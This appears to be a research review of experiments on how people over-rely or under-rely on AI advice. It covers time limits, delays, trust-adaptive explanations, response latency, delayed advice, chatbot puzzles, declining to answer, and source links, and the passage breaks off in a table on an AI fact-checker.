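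People changed their answer in 17.7% of cases after a two-second look and in 14.8% after a ten-second look. Hua and colleagues point out that part of the difference arose because first answers were less accurate after the shorter look, so they contradicted the program more often and gave people more occasions to switch. Switching was usually the right choice and raised average accuracy from 65% to 79%.

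The program's errors did not reduce accuracy significantly more under time pressure (*p* = 0.29), but each person saw only two errors at each viewing time. The results tended in the expected direction. Accuracy on the pairs the program got wrong fell by 44% of its initial level with two seconds of viewing, 45% with five and 31% with ten. An earlier experiment with easier photographs showed a similar pattern, also without significant results.

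Participants could hardly tell good advice from bad. Judging from the published figures, when the program's answer differed from theirs, they switched about half the time if it was right and a little over 40% of the time if it was wrong. They could no longer see the photographs, so they had to rely on their memory and their confidence. The time limit in this experiment made it harder for people to form their own view, whereas in the alien puzzles it also made it harder to check the AI's answer.

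Time pressure can also do harm when people have enough time. Crowd workers judging whether hotel reviews were genuine took about 30 seconds per review with no time limit, but rushed and took about 20 when the limit was 30 seconds. They then corrected fewer of their own mistakes when the AI was right and gave up more right answers when it was wrong. They apparently became worse at judging when to follow the AI, because if hurry had simply made them trust it more, they should have corrected more mistakes.

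Explanations did not prevent this. Without time pressure, short explanations written by a language model helped people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, but that benefit disappeared under the time limit.

### Would extra time help?

A time limit forces people to decide sooner than they would like. Extra time helps only if they use it to do something they could not do before. Suppose it takes 40 seconds to check an AI's answer. Raising the limit from 60 seconds to 120 changes nothing, but a limit of 20 seconds makes checking impossible, so over-reliance will probably rise. The same holds for the ten seconds the pathologists had, the 30-second limit in some chatbot experiments, and the lower end of the 10-to-25-second range in the student experiment.

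People still over-rely on AI advice when they have no time limit for each case. In the alien puzzles, participants who never had such a limit spent an average of 76 seconds on each patient and accepted 41% of the bad advice. They did have a reason to hurry, because they had 20 minutes to treat as many patients as possible. But allowing more time per puzzle would have made no difference to them, because their time per puzzle was already unlimited.

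People who choose to spend more time don't necessarily make better decisions either. In the hotel-review experiment, some participants would lose a bonus if they made mistakes. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but performed about as well as before. The task was so difficult that people did little better than guessing, and they may not have learned anything more by looking at a review for longer.

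With a good AI, extra time can make decisions worse. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* cites research by Rice and Keller (2009) in which operators with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed it and matched or outperformed it. In a simulated drone mission, time pressure also made people depend more on an aid that detected targets. That improved results when the aid was reliable and worsened them when it was not.

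The face-matching experiment comes closest to testing extra time, because people normally need only five or six seconds to compare two faces and some were given ten. The program's errors did less damage with ten seconds (31%) than with five (45%), which suggests that the longer look helped people to resist them. Over all the pairs, final accuracy was 79.3% after five seconds and 79.8% after ten.

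People who are used to hurrying may also not use extra time when they get it. In the first alien experiment, people who worked without a time limit and then with one were significantly faster the next time they had no limit, although practice may also have sped them up.

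## Pauses and delays before and after the advice

People who get a longer time limit can still answer at once, so some designers make them wait before they see the advice or before they can respond to it. Designers can also withhold the advice until people ask for it or give an answer that contradicts it. The delay then lasts as long as people take to decide.

### Explanations that depend on trust

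In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested explanations and pauses, which they used only when a person's trust in the AI was unusually low or high. Each participant worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. They answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, gave a final answer and then learned which answer was right. After each problem they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, which determined what the interface did on the next problem.

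Laypeople with university degrees chose between two answers to school science questions, such as which property of water makes it good at dissolving salts. Doctors chose among four diagnoses for computer-generated patients. Working alone, the laypeople were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%. The AI was right 71% of the time, and its stated confidence matched its accuracy. Some laypeople instead worked with an overconfident version that was right 64% of the time.

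Reliance rose with trust. Among doctors whose first answer differed from the AI's, those with high trust accepted 26% of its incorrect diagnoses, compared with 8% at lower levels of trust. When trust was low, doctors rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. But high trust may not have caused the extra mistakes, because a doctor who knows little about a disease has more reason to trust the AI and is also less able to catch its errors.

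When trust was below 5, the interface added a supporting explanation, in which the language model GPT-4o gave three or four sentences on why the AI's answer was right. When trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation, which kept the AI's answer but gave one or two reasons to doubt it. For a seven-year-old with a fever and a hoarse voice, the AI's diagnosis was acute laryngitis, and the counter-explanation was that pain around the right tonsil might indicate tonsillitis or pharyngitis.

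The table shows the changes at moments of low or high trust, compared with people who never got an explanation. The ranges cover the doctors and both groups of laypeople.

| | Supporting explanation, low trust | Counter-explanation, high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance | 13–31% lower | – |
| Over-reliance | – | 10–23% lower |
| Over-reliance plus under-reliance | 9–38% lower | 19–36% lower |
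| Correct final decisions | 10–19% higher | 8–20% higher |

The third row adds two error rates together, so it is not the share of decisions that were wrong. It shows that one error rate fell by more than the other rose, which would not have happened if people had simply become more wary or more trusting of all advice.

Explanations that appeared on every problem helped less. Constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. When laypeople with the overconfident AI trusted it highly, constant counter-explanations left them worse off than no explanation. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stop trusting explanations after seeing many misleading ones, and look less closely at counter-explanations that always appear.

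In a further test, 60 laypeople answered science questions with a real language model, LLaMA 3.1. Adapting the explanations to participants' trust reduced over-reliance from 56% to 42% when trust was high, and under-reliance from 65% to 44% when trust was low. Across both situations, correct decisions rose from 58% to 68%.

These comparisons are weaker than they look, because an explanation can change which decisions count as high-trust. If a counter-explanation lowers an easily misled person's trust from 9 to 7, their later decisions drop out of the high-trust group, and the remaining decisions look better even if nobody has learned to spot errors. Comparing all decisions on which the person and the AI initially disagreed avoids this problem, and the improvements in that comparison were smaller but mostly in the same direction. The groups were also small, with 20 doctors or 30 laypeople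 in each. In most groups, fewer than ten people made at least three decisions of the relevant kind at low or high trust.

A working system would also need an estimate of how much its users trust it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer this from the course of the session, for instance from how often the AI had recently been right, but their best estimate correlated only moderately with people's own ratings (r = 0.51). Asking users to rate their trust seems harmless, since people who had to do so relied on the AI about as much as people who didn't. But these ratings came from people who found out after every problem whether the AI had been right, and few doctors get such prompt feedback.

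### Ten seconds before the advice or ten seconds after it

Srinivasan and Thomason tested pauses only with laypeople and the well-calibrated AI. When trust was above 8, participants saw the AI's answer, read a request to consider it carefully and had to wait 10 seconds before responding. When trust was below 5, they saw the message "AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the AI's answer appeared. The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 38% in inappropriate reliance, comes from the explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason report, without giving numbers in the text, that the pause after the advice reduced over-reliance and made final decisions more accurate, while the message before the advice did neither.

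People had something useful to do in the 10 seconds after the advice, because they could weigh the AI's stated confidence against their own knowledge. Suppose a person is right with probability *h* on a two-option question, the AI states a confidence of *c*, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, the probability that the AI is right is

*c*(1 − *h*) / [*c*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *c*)*h*].

For a typical participant, *h* was 0.67. The AI was right in about 74% of disagreements when it was 85% confident, but only about 38% when it was 55% confident. The best simple policy was to switch whenever the AI's confidence exceeded 67%. Someone who always switched would have been right in about 55% of disagreements, compared with about 45% for someone who never did, so a pause that only made people switch less often would have lowered accuracy slightly. Since accuracy rose, people probably got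 better at choosing when to switch.

This pause comes close to a prompt to think again that adds no information, which is the test that could separate dual-process theory from the cost-benefit account. Its success favours dual-process theory, but not decisively, because people who have to wait anyway lose less time by checking the advice. The request to consider the advice carefully may also have helped without any wait. A group that got the request but could answer immediately would have shown how much the 10 seconds added.

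People who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer, so some of the explanation's benefit may have come from the wait. Nobody had that wait without an explanation when their trust was low.

The message before the advice closely resembles the 30-second wait in the meal experiment. Buçinca and colleagues hoped that a wait would lead people to accept less of the AI's wrong advice, whereas Srinivasan and Thomason hoped that distrustful people would take it as a sign of careful reasoning, although the AI did no extra reasoning, and accept more of the AI's correct advice.

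If a delay led people both to think about the case and to imagine the machine working hard, the effects would work against each other. Thinking about the case makes people harder to persuade, but imagining the machine's effort makes them easier to persuade, even when its answer is wrong.

There was little scope for either in this experiment. Participants had to look at the question for at least 10 seconds before answering, and they had already answered when the message appeared, whereas in the meal experiment the wait was people's first chance to study the photograph. Participants in *Adjust for Trust* had also learned after each question whether the AI was right, which was better evidence of its quality than how long it appeared to take.

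### Does a slow answer seem better?

Outside experiments on trust, people sometimes take slowness as a sign of thought. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people three writing or advice tasks, such as inventing a slogan or improving a reply to a friend who was thinking of changing career. Participants could ask GPT-4o for help as often as they liked. Its answers started after 2, 9 or 20 seconds and then appeared at the same pace for everyone.

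| Average rating out of 7 | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughtful | 5.76 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
| People who noticed a delay | 27% | 66% | 82% |

People rated the answers as significantly more thoughtful after waiting 9 or 20 seconds than after waiting 2. They also rated them as more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 against 6.19), but a 20-second wait did not significantly increase usefulness ratings. Trust in the information did not differ significantly between the groups.

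People sent about as many requests and copied about as much text whether they waited 2 seconds or 20. Tan and colleagues could not measure over-reliance because they did not plant errors in the answers, and copying doesn't necessarily show reliance, since a person may copy text to correct it. But the logs contain no evidence that the longer wait made people handle the answers more carefully.

Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 thought the AI was deliberating or processing. Only five, all in the 9-second group, described using the time themselves, for instance to reread the instructions. An empty wait therefore seems to prompt more thoughts about the AI than about the task. However, these participants had just asked for help and had no AI answer to check or case to judge while they waited.

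The higher ratings are a reason for caution, because if the same model seems more thoughtful when it is slow, its wrong answers will seem more thoughtful too. NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, the university's account of the study, warns that people may trust slower systems too much and asks whether users should know when designers manipulate the timing.

The effect may be weaker in everyday use. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Heavy traffic sometimes slowed the answers. Across 324,029 conversations, doubling the wait did not detectably raise an answer's chance of winning, and any increase was at most about 1.4 percentage points. It also made people 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a follow-up question.

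How an answer appeared on the screen made a much larger difference. New answers unfolded word by word, but the website sometimes showed a stored answer all at once. The same stored text won 57% of its decisive votes when it unfolded and 29% when it appeared at once, and people more often called it incorrect when it appeared at once. Delivery can therefore change people's opinion of a text's accuracy, though the votes don't show whether anyone acted on the answers.

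Slowness can also make people trust an AI less. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human predictions* (2020) found in experiments that people thought an algorithm's slow predictions were less accurate, and relied on them less. They expected prediction to be hard for people but easy for algorithms, so apparent effort did not improve their opinion of the algorithm. People may therefore see a pause as care when a chatbot drafts a delicate letter, but as a fault when a program produces a number.

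An early study supports slower advice. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) asked people to make judgements in simple visual tasks with help from an algorithm that responded quickly or slowly. Park's 2020 thesis on the same research, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, reports that with a slower response, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. If slowness had only made the algorithms seem more thoughtful, people should have followed the bad ones more as well.

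In interviews, participants said they had often used the wait to think about the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's. They had a picture to judge, so they had more to do while waiting than Tan and colleagues' participants, who were waiting for a draft. But the study compared good and bad algorithms, and each person worked with either a fast or a slow one. The results show that people formed a more accurate opinion of the algorithm as a whole, but not that they could spot its individual errors.

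### Advice on request, or only after a disagreement

An interface can hide its advice at first, which gives people time alone with a case without a countdown. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was a real face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew it could be wrong but not how often.

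In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer immediately on half the pairs and had to press a key to see it on the other half. They asked for it only 27% of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. When the AI was right, the odds of a correct decision were 13% lower with advice on request (*p* = 0.049). When it was wrong, they were about 40% higher, but this difference was not significant. Having to request the advice thus seems to have reduced the influence of both right and wrong answers.

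People who asked for advice tended to follow it, and did so more often than when it appeared automatically. They presumably asked when they were unsure, so this doesn't show that asking makes people credulous. But advice on request gives little protection when people need it most, because someone who can't decide whether two faces match will ask the AI and have little basis for rejecting a wrong reply.

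The second experiment always showed its 77 participants the AI's answer but let them request a score of how similar the faces were. People requested the score when they doubted the AI, and then followed its answer less. They requested it for 20% of the pairs the AI got wrong and 12% of those it got right, which suggests their doubts had some basis. But their doubts also led them to reject right answers, and overall accuracy again did not improve.

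In the third experiment, 86 people worked without AI on some pairs, saw the AI's answer immediately on others, and answered alone first on the rest. When they answered first, they saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and could then change their minds. They switched in 59% of the disagreements where the AI was right and in 16% of those where it was wrong, so they were fairly good at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

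Kokje and colleagues report that this arrangement lowered over-reliance from 2.1% to 0.9% of all decisions. The AI was wrong on only 7.5% of the pairs, so over-reliance fell from 28% to 12% of its errors. However, the 12% excludes everyone who made the same mistake as the AI before seeing any advice. They already agreed with the AI, so the interface showed them nothing and they had no chance to reconsider. The 28% includes such people, because among those who saw the advice immediately, there is no way to tell who would have made the mistake without it. When all final answers are counted, the result is reversed.

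| | Advice shown immediately | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer wrong when the AI was wrong | 28% | 38% |
| Final answer wrong when the AI was right | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Correct decisions, all pairs | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Of the 38%, about 26 points were mistakes people made on their own, and 12 were right answers they gave up after seeing the AI's wrong one. If people who saw the advice immediately would have been wrong just as often on their own, the AI's errors added only about two points to their error rate. Waiting to show the advice until people had given a different answer seems to have made wrong advice more harmful, perhaps because a contradiction draws attention to the AI's answer. It also made right advice more useful, and because the AI was right so often, overall accuracy was slightly higher, though not significantly.

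Kokje and colleagues' conclusion from all three experiments, that delayed advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, therefore fits the first experiment better than the third. They recommend choosing the arrangement according to the risk. Some extra scepticism may be worthwhile at passport control, but less so when speed matters more or when the AI is far more accurate than its users.

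People were also more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted right advice. They seem to have been reluctant to give up an answer they had committed to, even when they were right to do so. An enforced pause after the advice would not by itself create that commitment, which is one reason to test the pause separately from requiring people to answer first.

### Time spent on a chatbot's advice

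Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found no sign that people who spent longer on AI advice judged it better, as we might expect if pauses work by making people engage with the advice. They recruited 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from the American law-school admission test (LSAT) and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars. Participants answered each question alone and then saw advice written by GPT-4o. The researchers picked the advice at random from good and bad versions, so bad advice was common.

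One group saw the plain advice, and a second also saw a short disclaimer reminding them to verify it. A third saw the advice with red and pink highlights on the words the model had been less likely to choose. The fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves, for example by doing the last multiplication in an estimate of the number of beans.

The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the jars, any movement towards the advice counts as acceptance, and advice counts as bad if following it would not have improved the person's estimate.

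| | Good LSAT advice accepted | Bad LSAT advice accepted | Good jar advice accepted | Bad jar advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

Participants spent the longest on the advice when they had to work out the answer. For the jars, their ratio of time spent on the advice to time spent on the question was nearly twice that of people given the plain advice. Highlighting also increased the time spent on the advice significantly, and the disclaimer increased it the least.

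The extra time mainly made people more cautious about advice in general, whether it was good or bad. In the jar task, people who had to finish the calculation accepted bad advice less often, by 28 points, but also good advice, by 24 points. Many seem to have decided that the AI's number was not worth the arithmetic. On the LSAT questions, leaving out the answer reduced over-reliance by 19 points and acceptance of good advice by only 8, a better trade-off, although the 8-point drop could be due to chance.

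The disclaimer was the only intervention that significantly improved the balance between accepting good and bad advice. Bo and colleagues divide the acceptance rate for good advice by the rate for bad advice, so a ratio of 1 means that people can't tell the two apart. On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (*p* = 0.04). This is weak evidence for disclaimers, because it was the only significant result in 12 tests of the ratio across the two tasks. Bo and colleagues also acknowledge that people may stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer.

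People's confidence was also not a reliable sign of whether they had judged the advice well. On the LSAT questions, it rose more after they wrongly accepted or rejected advice than after they chose correctly (*p* = 0.02).

These results suggest that we can infer little about what people are doing from how long they take. A participant may spend a minute multiplying the layers of beans by the beans in each layer to work out the AI's estimate, without asking whether the number of layers was right. The results don't show that time is useless, because the researchers assigned the type of advice and not the time, and everyone had to answer alone first.

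## Reasoning and factual questions answered with a chatbot

Most of the AI advisers described so far gave a short answer, such as an ingredient or a diagnosis, and the researchers decided whether to add an explanation. A chatbot explains almost every answer, and its explanations usually read just as smoothly when the answer is wrong. If explanations reduce over-reliance only when they make errors easy to see, a chatbot's explanations should often fail to reduce it.

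### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents. Many people first think it costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Psychologists use puzzles like this in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how readily people question a first thought.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven such puzzles in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants in all. Each puzzle appeared beside a GPT-4o chat window, which participants could use as much as they liked before typing their own answer. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short rationale either way.

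The first experiment took place in a university laboratory. Of the 359 participants, 121 had no chatbot.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed the chatbot after opening the chat | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Correct answers, all participants | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

Accuracy rose by 25 points when the chatbot was right and fell by 14 when it was wrong (the paper's abstract says 15). People with the chatbot were more confident, averaging 77% compared with 65% for those without it. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

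The 80% rate of following wrong answers covers only people who chose to open the chat. When everyone is included, people asked the chatbot for advice and followed it on about 42% of the puzzles where it was wrong.

Many of the people who gave the chatbot's wrong answer would have been wrong anyway, because that answer is the one that comes to mind first. The published figures imply that people who left the chat closed were right about 45% of the time, much like people who had no chatbot. Those who opened it would therefore probably have been right about 46% of the time on their own. When the chatbot gave them a wrong answer, they were right at most 20% of the time. Out of 100 such people, about 80 gave the chatbot's wrong answer, but roughly 54 would have got the puzzle wrong without it.

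About 26 in 100 still lost a right answer, although they could have checked the chatbot's answer in seconds by adding two prices. In the maze experiments, people caught far more errors when checking was this easy. But people may see no reason to check "10 cents" because it looks right, unlike a highlighted route that runs through a wall.

### A time limit, and payment with feedback

In the second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had as long as they wanted. In the third, 238 people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. The other 212 got neither payment nor feedback. In both experiments, everyone solved one puzzle without the chatbot for comparison.

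| | Followed wrong answers | Followed right answers | Correct without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 74.6% | 80.3% | 46.9% |
| 30 seconds | 72.3% | 67.4% | 32.6% |
| No payment or feedback | 80.0% | 87.6% | 42.4% |
| Payment and feedback | 57.7% | 92.2% | 64.2% |

People with unlimited time followed wrong answers about as often as people with 30 seconds, so lack of time can't be the main reason for their over-reliance. The time limit may have increased over-reliance slightly more than the table suggests, because the researchers marked people who ran out of time as wrong and presumably counted them as not following the chatbot. This may also explain why the hurried group seemed to follow fewer right answers.

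The time limit did make people worse at replacing a wrong answer with a right one. Among people who had opened the chat and seen a wrong answer, 6% of those with 30 seconds rejected it and solved the puzzle, about 12 percentage points fewer than among those without a limit.

Shaw and Nave also report that a correct chatbot protected people from the effects of time pressure. For this finding, they compared people who chose to use the chatbot at least twice with people who used it once or never, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. In their pooled analysis of all participants, the time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points when the chatbot was right, as much as when people had no chatbot.

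Payment with feedback worked much better. It cut over-reliance by 22 points and slightly increased acceptance of right answers, a combination few remedies tested so far have achieved. People therefore did not simply become warier of the chatbot.

Because everyone in that group got both payment and feedback, the experiment can't show which mattered more. Feedback alone might have been enough, since it revealed that the chatbot was often wrong. The group also scored 22 points higher than the other group on the puzzle without the chatbot, so part of the improvement came from trying harder. Their accuracy was still about 19 points lower with wrong advice than on that puzzle, compared with a drop of about 12 points in the other group. The difference between these drops could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that payment and feedback made the chatbot's errors less harmful relative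 to what people could do alone.

People high in need for cognition did better when the chatbot was wrong, unlike in the meal experiment, where they followed wrong advice more often if it came with an explanation. In the first experiment, they seem to have done better because they opened the chat less often. Once they opened it, they were not significantly less likely than others to follow wrong answers (*p* = 0.41), though across all three experiments they were more likely to override them. People who trusted AI more were consistently more likely to follow its errors.

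### Does deference deserve the name "surrender"?

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces their own intuition and reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool such as a calculator but keeps thinking about the problem. In their theory, AI is a third system of thinking, "System 3", alongside fast and slow thinking.

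However, the experiments classified people by their answers, not by how closely they checked the chatbot's. When someone opened the chat and the chatbot gave a wrong answer, following it counted as surrender, while rejecting it and solving the puzzle counted as offloading. By this rule, 73% of these cases were surrender and 20% were offloading. In the other 7%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but made a different mistake.

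Someone who thought of "10 cents", consulted the chatbot to make sure and got the same answer would count as surrendering, although the chatbot had not changed their mind. Someone who read the rationale carefully and found it convincing would also count. But a person who copied a right answer without reading the rationale would not be counted in these percentages.

Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best policy, and on these puzzles it usually would be. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) quotes 2023 results in which ChatGPT-4 solved 96% of 150 new puzzles of this type, while people solved 38%. Participants familiar with ChatGPT had good reason to trust it, and the researchers hid that they had made it unreliable.

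The business school's own account of the study (Wharton Executive Education, 2026) concludes that the danger was deference to AI rather than AI itself, but deference also produced the 25-point gain. The chatbot was wrong half the time, yet someone who followed every answer would have been right on 50% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people working alone. Participants with access to the chatbot averaged about 51%.

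"Surrender" is therefore a poor name for trusting the chatbot at first. The word fits the third experiment better, where people had direct evidence of the chatbot's errors, simple arithmetic was enough to check each answer, and people still followed 58% of the wrong ones. But there were only seven puzzles, and some of those cases came early, before people had seen much feedback. Some participants may also have been unable to check the answers. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) cites studies arguing that scores on this kind of puzzle largely reflect numerical or other cognitive ability rather than a habit of reflection.

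The experiments also do not show why people deferred. Shaw and Nave suggest that fluent, confident answers discourage scrutiny, but they did not vary the chatbot's fluency or confidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on treating AI as human, notes that the experiments also did not test whether humanlike cues cause people to defer.

### Giving up "I don't know"

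People who don't know an answer can avoid a mistake by saying so, but most experiments on AI advice require an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let participants decline to answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

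The AI was Step 3.5 Flash, a language model the researchers chose because it was usually wrong on these questions. For example, its answer for Monica's car was a Fiat 500, but she drives a Toyota Aygo. The researchers also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all got Monica's car wrong but were often right on the other questions. The experiments therefore show how people respond to wrong answers, but not how often a chatbot would mislead them about films.

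In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost by saying "I don't know".

| Experiment | Payment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
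| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI advice, people almost stopped saying "I don't know", and they gave fewer correct answers even though they attempted more questions. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* leads with the fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, the largest of the eight falls. The smallest were in experiment 2, where participants also had to rate their confidence in each answer. Having to give a rating may have encouraged them to guess.

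In experiment 4, the advice appeared automatically, whereas in the others people had to request it. The results were much the same, so unlike the 80% figure in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, they don't depend on people choosing to ask for help.

Payment had a modest effect. Among people with AI advice, it raised "I don't know" answers by at most six points and correct answers by five to seven. When the advice was optional, people also requested it slightly less often, on about 4.5 to 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.3 to 5.4.

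Even with payment, people lost money by following the AI. In experiment 3, people without AI answered 27% of questions right and about 32% wrong, losing an average of half a cent per question. People with AI answered 16% right and about 76% wrong, losing an average of 6 cents per question, whereas declining every question would have lost them nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, since the tool was usually wrong. But participants had no obvious way of knowing that, so it was reasonable to trust the AI, as Collins argued about the student experiments. In experiment 2, participants who could earn or lose money rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 with AI and 38 without it. The payment rule made answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above 50%, so people as confident as those with AI should have answered.

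People may therefore have said "I don't know" less often because of ordinary over-reliance: they believed the AI, so they had no reason to hold back. Marcoccia and colleagues propose instead that having an answer available changes people's standard for deciding whether they know enough. Researchers could test this by comparing equally confident people with and without AI to see whether those with AI are still less willing to decline to answer.

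The drop in correct answers is harder to excuse. Without payment, people answered about 28% of the questions correctly alone and 9% with AI, so some must have given up answers they would have got right, rather than only using the AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

Payment alone also seems to have had a smaller effect here than payment with feedback had on Shaw and Nave's participants. The reasons may be the lack of feedback and the type of question, since people can work out the price of a ball but not the colour of a uniform. On the cost-benefit account, payment encourages checking only if people have some way to check. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere, so the small gain in accuracy may have come from web searches as well as from people trusting their memory.

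### Explanations, links and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot's explanations contribute to over-reliance by comparing the same answers with and without explanations. The study involved 308 people and a fictional chatbot called Theta. Each person answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil.

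Theta was right on half the questions. Its answers came with or without a one-paragraph explanation written by ChatGPT or a similar program, and with or without three links to sources. The last two columns of the table show the share of correct decisions, calculated from the acceptance rates, first for Theta and then for a chatbot that is right 80% of the time.

| Theta's reply | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions, Theta | Correct decisions, 80% accurate chatbot |
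|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 45% | 58% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 66% |
| Links | 73% | 68% | 53% | 65% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 52% | 69% |

In the top row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study answered correctly. The wrong answer usually sounded more plausible, and many participants would have chosen it without Theta.

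Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. They also made people less curious. When Theta gave a right answer without links, 71% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question after seeing only the answer, compared with 28% after seeing an explanation. Ordinary chatbot explanations therefore seem to discourage the deliberation that reflective explanations are designed to encourage.

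If a chatbot is right 80% of the time, the calculation in the table suggests that people would still make more correct decisions with explanations than without them, because the extra right answers they accept would outnumber the extra wrong ones. The figures are rough, since people would probably respond differently to easier questions and a better chatbot.

Links increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, so they helped people tell the two apart. Adding an explanation to the links brought acceptance of wrong answers back up, from 68% to 77%.

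Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link answered correctly 37% of the time and spent about twice as long on the question as people who had links but ignored them, who answered correctly 24% of the time. The researchers did not assign people to open links, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. Even the people who opened links accepted most of the wrong answers, although the linked pages were generally accurate and relevant. Chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims, and such links would presumably help less.

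Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For the question about Brazil, Theta's answer was yes, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. This difference supports the argument that explanations help when they make errors easy to see. However, only three questions had contradictory explanations, and the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those questions may have differed in other ways. The 70% acceptance rate is also still high, given that people could have refuted these answers from the explanation itself.

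Asking the chatbot to reconsider did not help much either. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered three questions each with ChatGPT, then tried the same questions again using suggested prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, though their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. Prompts like these have the chatbot do the explaining, whereas the questions put to users reviewing an AI's plans required the users to think of reasons themselves.

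Checking sources looked more promising. Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had looked at its sources. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and a participant who had accepted its answer found the mistake by following a source.

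### Evidence on the same screen

Most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a link, but far more people read the evidence when it is on the same page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims with an AI fact-checker. The interface showed the AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and boxes that opened to show two documents. Almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim.

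One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without producing as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged this false with 31% certainty. The documents showed that the claim came from a misleadingly shortened quotation, and that the original said a windmill on a good site might take three years or less to produce as much energy as its construction used.

A third of participants got an explanation of the verdict, a third got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty and a third got neither. Participants could use the AI's prediction or choose to "do more research".

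| | Right predictions used | Wrong predictions used | Opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 83% |
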